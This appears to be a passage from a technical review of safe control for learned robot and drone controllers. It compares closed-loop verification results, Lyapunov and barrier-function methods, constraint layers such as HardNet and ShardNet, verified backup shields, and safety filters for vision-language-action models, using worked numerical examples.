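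In lane following, the gap in steps makes the baselines look worse than they are. RESPO, one of the baselines, was proved safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, but its score is 7 because a few cells failed earlier. VSRL covered the remaining 0.2%, but its reward was 44% lower. The difference is more important for the three-dimensional drone, where four of the five baselines could not be proved safe for 15 steps from any starting cell, and even the safest one broke a rule from nearly 12% of sampled starts.

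The horizons are short in real time. The drones' controllers act every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds, while a full episode lasts ten seconds. Wu and colleagues tested the rest of the episode by sampling 10 million starting states for each task, and VSRL had no violations. If the samples are independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3 in 10 million for starting states drawn the same way. This is much stronger evidence than 60 episodes can give, but it is not a proof.

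The proofs also depend on the obstacles, each of which is either fixed or moves along a known path at constant speed. If somebody puts a box in a new place, the designer has to run the verifier again and may have to retrain the controller.

### When the model is wrong

VSRL's proof applies to the learned model $F$, and a real drone will not move exactly as a network with two layers of six units predicts. In the cart example, the highest next position under the model is 1. If the real cart can end up at most 0.1 further along than predicted, it stays within the limit because it reaches at most 1.1, but an error of 0.3 could take it to 1.3, which breaks the limit.

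A designer can include the error in the model by writing $x'=x+0.5u+e$, with $e$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The verifier then widens the range of possible positions by $\varepsilon$ on each side at every step. How much the errors accumulate depends on the controller. The cart's controller corrects earlier errors, because from any position above 0.5 it returns the cart to 1 before the next error occurs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cart never passes 1.1. If the controller switched off once the cart reached 1, three errors of 0.1 in the same direction would take it to 1.3. When errors accumulate like this, the designer has to accept a shorter horizon, a smaller set of starting states or a more cautious controller.

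Verifiers can already handle such error terms. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual exercise in which four tools try to verify neural controllers in closed loop. In one problem, a simplified car has to reach a goal within ten seconds, and its acceleration can differ from the model by up to 0.0001. The tool CORA proved this in eight seconds. But an error that small can change the car's speed by only 0.001 over the whole run, so the result does not show whether the proof would hold with a realistic error.

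It can also be hard to find a reliable value for $\varepsilon$. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) suggests conformal prediction, which sets the bound from the model's errors on data it has not seen. The bound then holds with a chosen probability. If it has a 1% chance of failing at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps can be as high as 50%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a failure rate of 0.1% per step and at least 999 measured errors, gathered under the conditions the controller will face. The safety guarantee is then probabilistic and no longer covers every trajectory of the real machine.

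### Training without a reward

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) goes further than VSRL and trains the controller entirely on computed bounds, with no reward from the environment. "Relaxed" refers to a fast verifier that gives looser bounds than an exact one. In every training round, CROWN computes a box of possible states for each step. The loss falls as the boxes approach the goal, stay clear of obstacles and shrink.

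Chaudhury and colleagues tested the size term on a unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. They trained one controller with a weight of 4 on box size and another with a weight of 0.05. The vehicle behaved almost identically with both, but the bounds were much tighter for the first. Training can therefore make a controller easier to verify without visibly changing its behaviour. They also verified that the unicycle would avoid two obstacles for 24 steps, and that a drone model with six state variables would do the same for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds each.

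A penalty alone does not guarantee safety, so the proof still comes from checking the finished controller. When that check fails, Chaudhury and colleagues suggest using separate controllers for different starting states, as VSRL does.

Sasaki and colleagues report a larger effect on verification time. In a task where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from standard training and had to split the starting states repeatedly to do it. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained on sets of states instead of single points.

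### Proofs without a time limit

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee than a forward-invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. The same bounds can sometimes prove both. In the cart example, a cart that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 is between 0.5 and 1 after one step, which is still inside the starting range. The bounds for one step therefore prove that the cart stays between 0 and 1 for as long as the model holds.

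Chaudhury and colleagues trained a unicycle controller for this property by penalizing changes in the boxes late in the run. The box at step 23 lies entirely inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the earlier box. That box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is 1 unit across, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes another approach, which divides the state space into a finite number of cells and records which cells can lead to which others. If no chain of cells leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system is safe indefinitely. The test case was a controller for a taxiing aircraft.

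A proof of stability shows that a system returns to a target state and settles there. It usually uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which falls as the system moves. For the cart, $V(x)=(x-1)^2$ works. It falls from 1 at position 0 to 0.25 at position 0.5 and 0 at position 1. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is sure to return to the target.

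Stability alone does not guarantee safety, because a drone can hit a wall on its way back to the target. But since $V$ never rises, every set $V(x)\le c$ within the proved region is forward-invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it. For the cart, $V(x)\le0.04$ covers positions from 0.8 to 1.2, so any cart that starts there stays within the limit. The set $V(x)\le1$ includes the start at 0 but extends to position 2, so it does not prove that a cart starting at 0 stays within the limit.

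Researchers now often train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and verify the pair. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) adapts α,β-CROWN to verify such pairs for continuous-time systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that $V$ is positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It also enlarges the proved region after training and leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

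Near the target, the fall in $V$ is close to zero, so a verifier that allows a small numerical tolerance may be unable to confirm it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that some earlier methods cannot certify convergence in this area. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) handles the area separately for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. The solver dReal verified the conditions on $V$ over a region of states, and a standard test on a linear approximation showed that small deviations near the target die out.

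### The present scale of closed-loop proofs

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes the use of these methods as limited for systems with many state variables and for long horizons. Results reported since 2024 show how the limits vary with the problem:

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
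| Drone avoiding obstacles | 12 | 0.3 s | Proved safe | Wu and colleagues |
| Drone reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | Proved | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a reduced set of starts | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Six linked drones | 72 | 2 s | Positions bounded, no safety proof | Shen and Chou |

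Sasaki and colleagues obtained their results with CORA. It verified the drone's altitude in 33 seconds, using set shapes that preserve more of the links between variables than boxes do. That task has no obstacles, so its longer horizon is not directly comparable with VSRL's. For the cart, the range of each variable had to be shrunk to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed bounds grew until they were useless. A system with four variables can therefore be harder to verify than one with twelve.

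Shen and Chou computed bounds for the six drones in 0.2 seconds. On average, the bounds on position were 1.37 times as wide as the range they found by sampling. But when they tested a single drone with a neural controller over horizons five times longer than in their main test, 42% of the trajectories had infinite bounds. Splitting the starting states reduced this to 24%.

Closed-loop results can also depend on assumptions about people. Sasaki and colleagues include VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. When the model always used the middle one, CORA proved that the aircraft would stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps in two of the four starting conditions. With the worst acceleration, CORA could prove this in only one condition and found violations in the other three.

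### Whether anyone has verified a transformer policy

No one appears to have published a proof that a transformer policy keeps a closed loop safe on every trajectory. Verifiers can check a transformer on its own, outside a control loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists transformer support in α,β-CROWN. But the closed-loop problems in Sasaki and colleagues' exercise all use feedforward networks, which take only the current state as input.

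A policy such as CDT would be harder to verify because it also uses recent history. For a robot with twelve state variables and four motors, a ten-step window of states, actions, returns-to-go and costs-to-go contains 176 numbers. The verifier would have to track how these numbers depend on one another and would need a model of the rewards and costs as well as the motion. CDT also draws its actions at random, so a proof would have to either cover every action it might draw or apply only to a version that always uses the centre of its action distribution.

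The closest result is statistical. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to imitate the best possible controller for 28 linear systems, including motors and robot arms. They scored the transformer on a combination of distance from the target and control effort, where lower is better. For each system, they ran 200 trials and set a threshold at the largest excess over the best possible score. They then ran 1,000 new trials of 500 steps each and counted how often the excess was above that threshold.

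For every system, the chance of exceeding the threshold was below 3.1%, with 95% confidence. The thresholds varied greatly. On twenty systems, the transformer's score was within 10% of the best possible, but for an inverted pendulum the threshold allowed a score twelve times the best possible.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove that the transformer keeps a system inside a forward-invariant region if the transformer's errors are small enough. They do not calculate the constants needed to apply this theorem to any of the 28 systems. Instead, they test whether trajectories stay in a chosen region for four of the systems, and put the chance of failure at no more than 1.1% for each, again with 95% confidence.

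## ShardNet and safety filters: enforcing a limit on every action

An engineer can put a limit on a transformer policy without verifying the policy. The engineer adds a component that changes any action outside an allowed set, and then has to prove only that the allowed actions keep the system safe. The policy can be any size, because the proof doesn't depend on which action the policy proposes.

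This component can be the last layer of the network, so that training takes it into account, or a separate filter that corrects actions at run time. Either way, the engineer needs a rule that gives the allowed actions in each state.

### Turning a safe region into a speed limit

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m, and its controller sets the speed $v$ directly. At position $x$, the distance left is $h=10-x$, and the vehicle is safe as long as $h$ is not negative. A rule that forbids only contact with the wall would act too late, so the engineer limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

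$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how close the vehicle may get to the wall while driving fast. This requirement is called the control barrier condition, and $h$ is a control barrier function if there is always an available action that satisfies it.

For the vehicle, $\dot h=-v$, so the condition becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the speed in metres per second may be at most half the distance left in metres. At 8 m the vehicle has 2 m left, so its limit is 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s, but it leaves an output of 0.6 m/s unchanged. From 8 m, a vehicle that always drives at the limit has 1.2 m left after one second and 0.16 m after five, and it never reaches the wall. The region $h\ge0$ is forward-invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit.

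The filter also has to update the speed often enough. If it does so every $T$ seconds, the vehicle can travel up to $\alpha hT$ between updates, which stays within the remaining distance $h$ only if $\alpha T\le1$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an update every three seconds, a vehicle 2 m from the wall moving at the 1 m/s limit would need 3 m before the next update, so it would crash.

A related tool, the barrier certificate, proves that one specific controller is safe. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use a function $B$ that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling over time wherever it equals zero. The system can't reach an unsafe state, because $B$ would first have to rise through zero. They train one network for the controller and another for $B$ together, and a solver then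 checks the three conditions. In one example, a controller with five hidden neurons steers a car that starts within 1 unit of a line and must stay within 5 units of it. A control barrier function instead requires only that a safe action exists in each state, so an engineer can use it with any policy.

### Building the limit into the network

HardNet, the method of Min and Azizan, puts the limit in the final layer. If the raw output is a speed $v$ and the limit is $v_{\max}$, the layer returns

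$$v-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-v_{\max}).$$

If the proposed speed is 3 m/s and the limit is 1 m/s, the layer subtracts the excess of 2 m/s, which gives $3-2=1$. When there are several linear limits, the layer moves the output to satisfy the limits it breaks. It moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the other limits, so that fixing one violation doesn't cause another. Min and Azizan prove that, under mild conditions, a network with this layer can still approximate any function that satisfies the limits.

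HardNet requires the set of allowed actions to be convex, which means that every action on the straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed. Many safety rules don't have this property. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a robot may be allowed to steer 10 to 30 degrees to the left or right, but not at the angles between those two ranges.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides such sets into polyhedra, which are convex shapes with flat sides. A second network, the classifier, predicts how far the proposed action is from each polyhedron. The program leaves the action unchanged if it is already allowed. Otherwise, it excludes polyhedra that contain no action for the current state and projects the action onto the remaining polyhedron with the smallest predicted distance.

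Suppose the raw output is a turn of 4 degrees to the right, and the nearest allowed action is 10 degrees to the right. If the classifier wrongly chooses the other polyhedron, the robot turns 10 degrees to the left, which is a larger change but still allowed. The guarantee therefore holds however badly the classifier is trained, although bad training can reduce performance.

### What ShardNet needs to know

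A safety rule usually applies to the system's next state, while ShardNet limits the action. To connect the two, Chung and Kousik need a piecewise affine model of the system, made up of linear formulas with constants, each valid in its own region. They work backwards through the model to find every combination of state and action that leads into the safe set. For such a model, this calculation is exact and gives a union of polyhedra. While the system runs, the program inserts the current state, which leaves limits on the action alone.

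For example, if the cart that moves according to $x'=x+0.5u$ is at 1 and its next position must be between 0 and 1.2, the command $u$ must be between −2 and 0.4.

The safe set also has to be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that such sets are hard to find and that this limits ShardNet to simple systems in practice. In theory, the model could be a learned ReLU network, since these networks are piecewise affine.

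ShardNet was tested on a double integrator, a standard model of an object moving along a line, whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller had to imitate a simple linear rule while staying within a safe set made of two polyhedra. The loss was the average squared difference between the controller's output and the rule's.

| Controller | Loss | Stays in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a safety limit | 0.000008 | No, many violations |
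| Repaired after training | 0.8 | Yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | Yes, from before training began |

The first controller copied the rule almost perfectly and often left the safe set, so the rule itself must be unsafe in places. Any safe controller therefore has to depart from the rule and incur some loss. The repair method has to balance safety against reducing this loss, while ShardNet's training can focus entirely on reducing it because the final layer enforces safety.

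In a second test, learned ReLU networks defined the safe sets. Each set contained the states where its network's output is zero or less for some action. Each network converted into between 5,325 and 13,251 polyhedra, even though a double integrator has only two state variables. Chung and Kousik verified two of the safe sets and left the third unverified. They then ran ShardNet for ten steps from 3,000 starting states in each set.

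There were no violations on the verified sets. On the unverified set, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply, 20 runs (0.667%) broke the safety rule and 5 (0.167%) reached a state with no allowed action. Chung and Kousik call these measured failure rates promising for cases where about 1% is tolerable, but the runs were short, and longer ones would give the system more chances to fail.

### A verified controller as a backup

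A filter can also hand control to a simpler controller. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) build a shield from linear controllers, which multiply the state by a fixed matrix to get an action. The shield switches between these controllers on a schedule, for example every 100 steps. Because linear controllers are much easier to analyse than neural networks, the verifier can compute reachable sets for the whole schedule and check that none of them contains an unsafe state.

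At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the neural network's action and under the backup's. It accepts the network's action if every state it could lead to lies in the region verified for the backup or in the original set of starting states. Otherwise, the shield uses the backup's action.

The size of the verified region depends on how much noise the proof covers. Suppose the backup would take a vehicle to 5.0 m, the proof covers noise of up to 0.3 m, and the real noise is at most 0.1 m. The network's action may then aim for any point within 0.2 m of 5.0 m. If the real noise were also up to 0.3 m, the network would have to aim for the same point as the backup, unless its action led back to the starting set.

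Xiong and Jagannathan prove that the shielded system stays safe for the verified number of steps, which was 500 or 1,000 in their tests. The proof assumes linear dynamics, which may change over time, and noise that stays within known limits. For a nonlinear system, they suggest using a linear approximation and treating its error as extra noise.

The largest system verified within an hour has 896 state variables, far more than the twelve in VSRL's hardest task. It consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model with different random offsets, which may be easier to verify than one machine with 896 closely linked variables. The proof covers only the backup and the shield, so the neural network doesn't make it harder.

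### When the measured position is wrong

All these methods calculate the allowed actions from a measured state. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reads 8 m, but the vehicle is at 9 m. Only 1 m is left, so the correct limit is 0.5 m/s, but the filter allows 1 m/s. If the error stays constant, a vehicle driving at the calculated limit hits the wall at 0.5 m/s after 1.4 seconds. At that moment, the calculated distance to the wall is still 1 m, and the filter has recorded no violation.

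The sensing error voids the guarantee for the real vehicle, and an error in the dynamics model can do the same.

If the engineer knows that the error is never more than 1 m, the filter can subtract 1 m from the measured distance. At a reading of 8 m, it then allows 0.5 m/s. The vehicle may therefore stop too early. With an accurate sensor it approaches 9 m, and with an error of 1 m in the safe direction it gets no further than 8 m. A camera system that sometimes fails to detect the wall has no such limit on its error, so no fixed margin can restore the guarantee.

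### Training and filtering on large robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. These models are far too large for the closed-loop verifiers described above, so researchers have tried both cost budgets and filters on them.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model with constrained reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the method uses a CMDP to maximize task return subject to a separate budget for each kind of safety cost. The researchers define unsafe events, deliberately provoke them in simulation, and train the model on the resulting costs. Their test environment, Safety-CHORES, has generated indoor scenes with corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment and groups of fragile objects, so it covers some of the side effects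 that Safety Gym represents with vases.

According to its project page, *SafeVLA* reduced cumulative cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, the previous best method, and increased task success by 3.85%. An operator can't tell from this reduction whether the robot met a particular budget. If the cost fell from 60 to 10, it would be 83% lower but still twice a budget of 5.

A low cost can also mean that a robot stopped early. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore reports cost together with task completion and episode length when it tests trained SafeVLA models with different methods for choosing actions.

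Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, leave the robot model unchanged and add a barrier filter called AEGIS. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds this obstacle in the image, and depth cameras convert it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The program fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the points. Another ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand.
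4. At each step, the filter finds the movement closest to the model's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition, where $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids.

The filter takes 0.36 milliseconds to run, less than 2% of the time for one control step. The control loop runs 20 times a second and $\alpha$ is 10, so $\alpha T=0.5$. When the hand moves straight toward a fixed obstacle, between updates it can therefore cover at most half the remaining distance.

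Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, on a robot arm in simulation. Their benchmark has 1,600 episodes, with obstacles either close to the target object or in the arm's path. The filter and the model control only the hand's position in one setting, and both its position and rotation in the other.

| Setting | Policy | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
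|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter prevented most collisions without new training. But the robot still hit something in 22% of episodes in the first setting and 31% in the second.

These results don't show whether training or filtering is safer, because the two studies use different robots, environments and measures. The SafeVLA study measures accumulated cost for a mobile robot, while the AEGIS study counts collisions for a fixed arm. SafeVLA limits an episode's total cost only on average, but that cost can include any hazard the designers defined. AEGIS limits every command, but only to prevent the robot's hand from hitting one obstacle.

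*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing expected cost, as SafeVLA does, can leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Despite its name, ShieldVLA is also a training method. It learns which states are still safe, maximizes reward in those states, and trains the robot to recover near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57% less cumulative cost than SafeVLA on average and a task success rate 0.13 higher. ShieldVLA learns the boundary between safe and unsafe states from images and a vision-language model's safety scores, so, like FISOR, it has no proof that the boundary is right.

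### Why a filter with a theorem still has collisions

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand guarded by AEGIS will not hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system identifies the right obstacle, and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. The collisions occurred where these assumptions failed or where the theorem didn't apply:

- **Wrong obstacle.** The vision-language model can name the wrong object. Since AEGIS considers only one, the filter then does nothing to protect the others.
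- **Wrong place or shape.** The detector or the depth measurement can put the ellipsoid in the wrong place. The program also discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre of the cloud to remove stray measurements. For a pan with a long handle, these points could include the end of the handle.
- **Rest of the arm.** The theorem covers only the hand, so the elbow or forearm can still hit something.

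Hu and colleagues show a run in which $h$ falls as the hand approaches an obstacle but stays positive, and they treat this as evidence that the filter works. The run shows that the two ellipsoids stayed apart in the calculation. But $h$ measures the distance between estimated shapes, so, like the calculated distance to the wall, it can stay positive during a real collision.

The theorem still helps narrow down the cause of a collision. If the hand hits the chosen obstacle, either the perception failed or the arm didn't move as the model predicted. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception and to unprotected parts of the arm rather than to the control calculation. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes another barrier filter for these models. It is guided by the robot model's attention, which is the set of weights the model gives to different parts of its input.

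### Whether filters reduce performance

A filter can change a good action into a worse one, and the policy may then be unable to continue. AEGIS sometimes lifts the hand to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the model can behave erratically and fail to return to the task. On the benchmark's longest tasks, with control of position and rotation, AEGIS reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

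Across all tasks, however, AEGIS raised the success rate in both settings, because collisions also cause failures. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target.

Correcting the action while the model is still generating it can reduce the harm. π0.5 generates an action by starting from noise and refining it in steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the safety correction during these steps, so that later steps can adapt to it. On the same benchmark, this method completed 81.62% of tasks, compared with 68.13% for AEGIS, and avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes, compared with 77.85%. This fits the explanation that corrections after generation push the model into unfamiliar states.

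Another option is to train with the limit in place. Min and Azizan steered a simulated unicycle past two obstacles and scored each controller on a combination of distance from the target and control effort, where lower is better. They also added up violations of the barrier condition over each run.

| Controller | Score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller with a barrier filter | 948 | 0 |
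| Network without a limit | 422 | 158 |
| Network with a penalty for violations | 480 | 7 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

HardNet's score was 23% worse than the unlimited network's, while the filtered controller's was more than twice as high. This comparison makes filtering look somewhat worse than it is, because the filter worked on a controller designed without regard to obstacles, while HardNet also had a trained network. Filtering the unlimited network would have shown more clearly how much of HardNet's advantage comes from training with the limit.

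Xiong and Jagannathan also used their shield during training, where it prevented every violation. Training with the same algorithm, PPO, but without the shield caused anywhere from 3 violations on one task to more than 3.5 million on another. In use, the shielded controllers earned more reward than the ordinary PPO controllers on 19 of 24 tasks. On the tasks where they did worse, they earned 60% to 76% as much.

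A filter also doesn't plan. The vehicle in front of the wall stays safe by slowing down, but if its destination is behind the wall, it creeps forward and never arrives. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues that run-time interventions don't train the model on costs that arise later. It predicts these costs with a learned video model and uses them in constrained training. This training shapes the policy's route, while the filter limits each command, so an operator can use both.

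### When no action is allowed

For a robot that can stop at once among fixed obstacles, standing still always satisfies the barrier condition, because the distance doesn't change. But real vehicles need time to brake. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs $3^2/(2\times2)=2.25$ m to stop, so no command can prevent a crash.

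The problem is that the chosen safe set ignored braking. A suitable set contains only the states with $v^2\le4h$, where $h$ is the distance left. At 2 m, the highest safe speed is 2.83 m/s. A filter that enforces $v^2\le4h$ from the start never lets the vehicle reach 3 m/s at that distance.

Moving obstacles can cause the same problem. If a forklift is 1 m away and approaching at 1 m/s, the barrier condition with $\alpha=0.5$ requires the robot to retreat at 0.5 m/s or more. A robot that can reverse at only 0.3 m/s has no allowed action. A second forklift behind the robot could rule out the retreat even for a faster robot. AEGIS avoids such conflicts between obstacles only because it considers one obstacle at a time.

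ShardNet can detect the problem because every polyhedron is then empty for the current state. Chung and Kousik recommend pairing ShardNet with a backup policy that tries to recover or at least fail gracefully. In Xiong and Jagannathan's shield, the backup always has an action within the verified number of steps if the system starts in the verified set and the noise stays within its limits.

### Filtering a cumulative budget

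None of these filters enforces a budget for total cost, but a designer could use the same parts to build one that does. The following rule is derived here, and its guarantee depends on a model of both motion and costs.

Suppose a verified backup controller is available, and let $W(s)$ be the highest total cost it could still incur from state $s$ under any disturbance the model allows. With a remaining budget $b$, the filter accepts an action only if, for every possible next state $s'$,

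$$c+W(s')\le b ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step. Otherwise, the backup acts.

If the original budget is at least $W$ at the starting state, no trajectory of the model can exceed that budget. After an accepted action, the remaining budget is $b-c$, which still covers the backup's worst-case cost from the next state. If the action is rejected, the backup acts instead, and $W(s)$ already includes the cost of its action and everything that follows. BCRL makes a similar comparison, but with a learned estimate of expected cost, so its theorem limits only the average cost.

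For example, a delivery robot with a budget of 10 has used 7 and can choose between two routes:

| Route | Highest cost of the next step | Highest cost for the backup afterwards | Total | Remaining budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle | 2 | 2 | 4 | Blocked |
| Around the shelves | 1 | 0 | 1 | Allowed |

A filter that checked only the next step would let the robot enter the aisle, because 2 is less than 3. The robot might then have to exceed its budget by 1 to get out.

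The filter could also provide the stopping rule that CDT lacks, by blocking any action whose worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget.

A robot usually can't stop incurring costs the moment its budget runs out. If a car incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 1 m/s and can slow down by 0.5 m/s per step, a car at 3 m/s will be above the limit for three more steps, at 2.5, 2 and 1.5 m/s, so it has to start braking while it still has 3 units left. Costs can also come in large amounts. If 4 units remain and breaking a vase costs 5, the filter has to prevent any breakage, and the 4 units stay unused unless smaller costs occur. If costs are reported late, the filter needs a further reserve, because it has to assume the highest possible cost for every step not yet reported.

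Sometimes a filter can't guarantee the budget, however much of it is held in reserve. The gremlins in Safety Gym move by themselves. If, in the model, one can keep touching a robot that can't get away, the cost can rise by 1 at every step whatever the robot does. With 900 steps left, $W$ is then 900, far more than a budget of 25.
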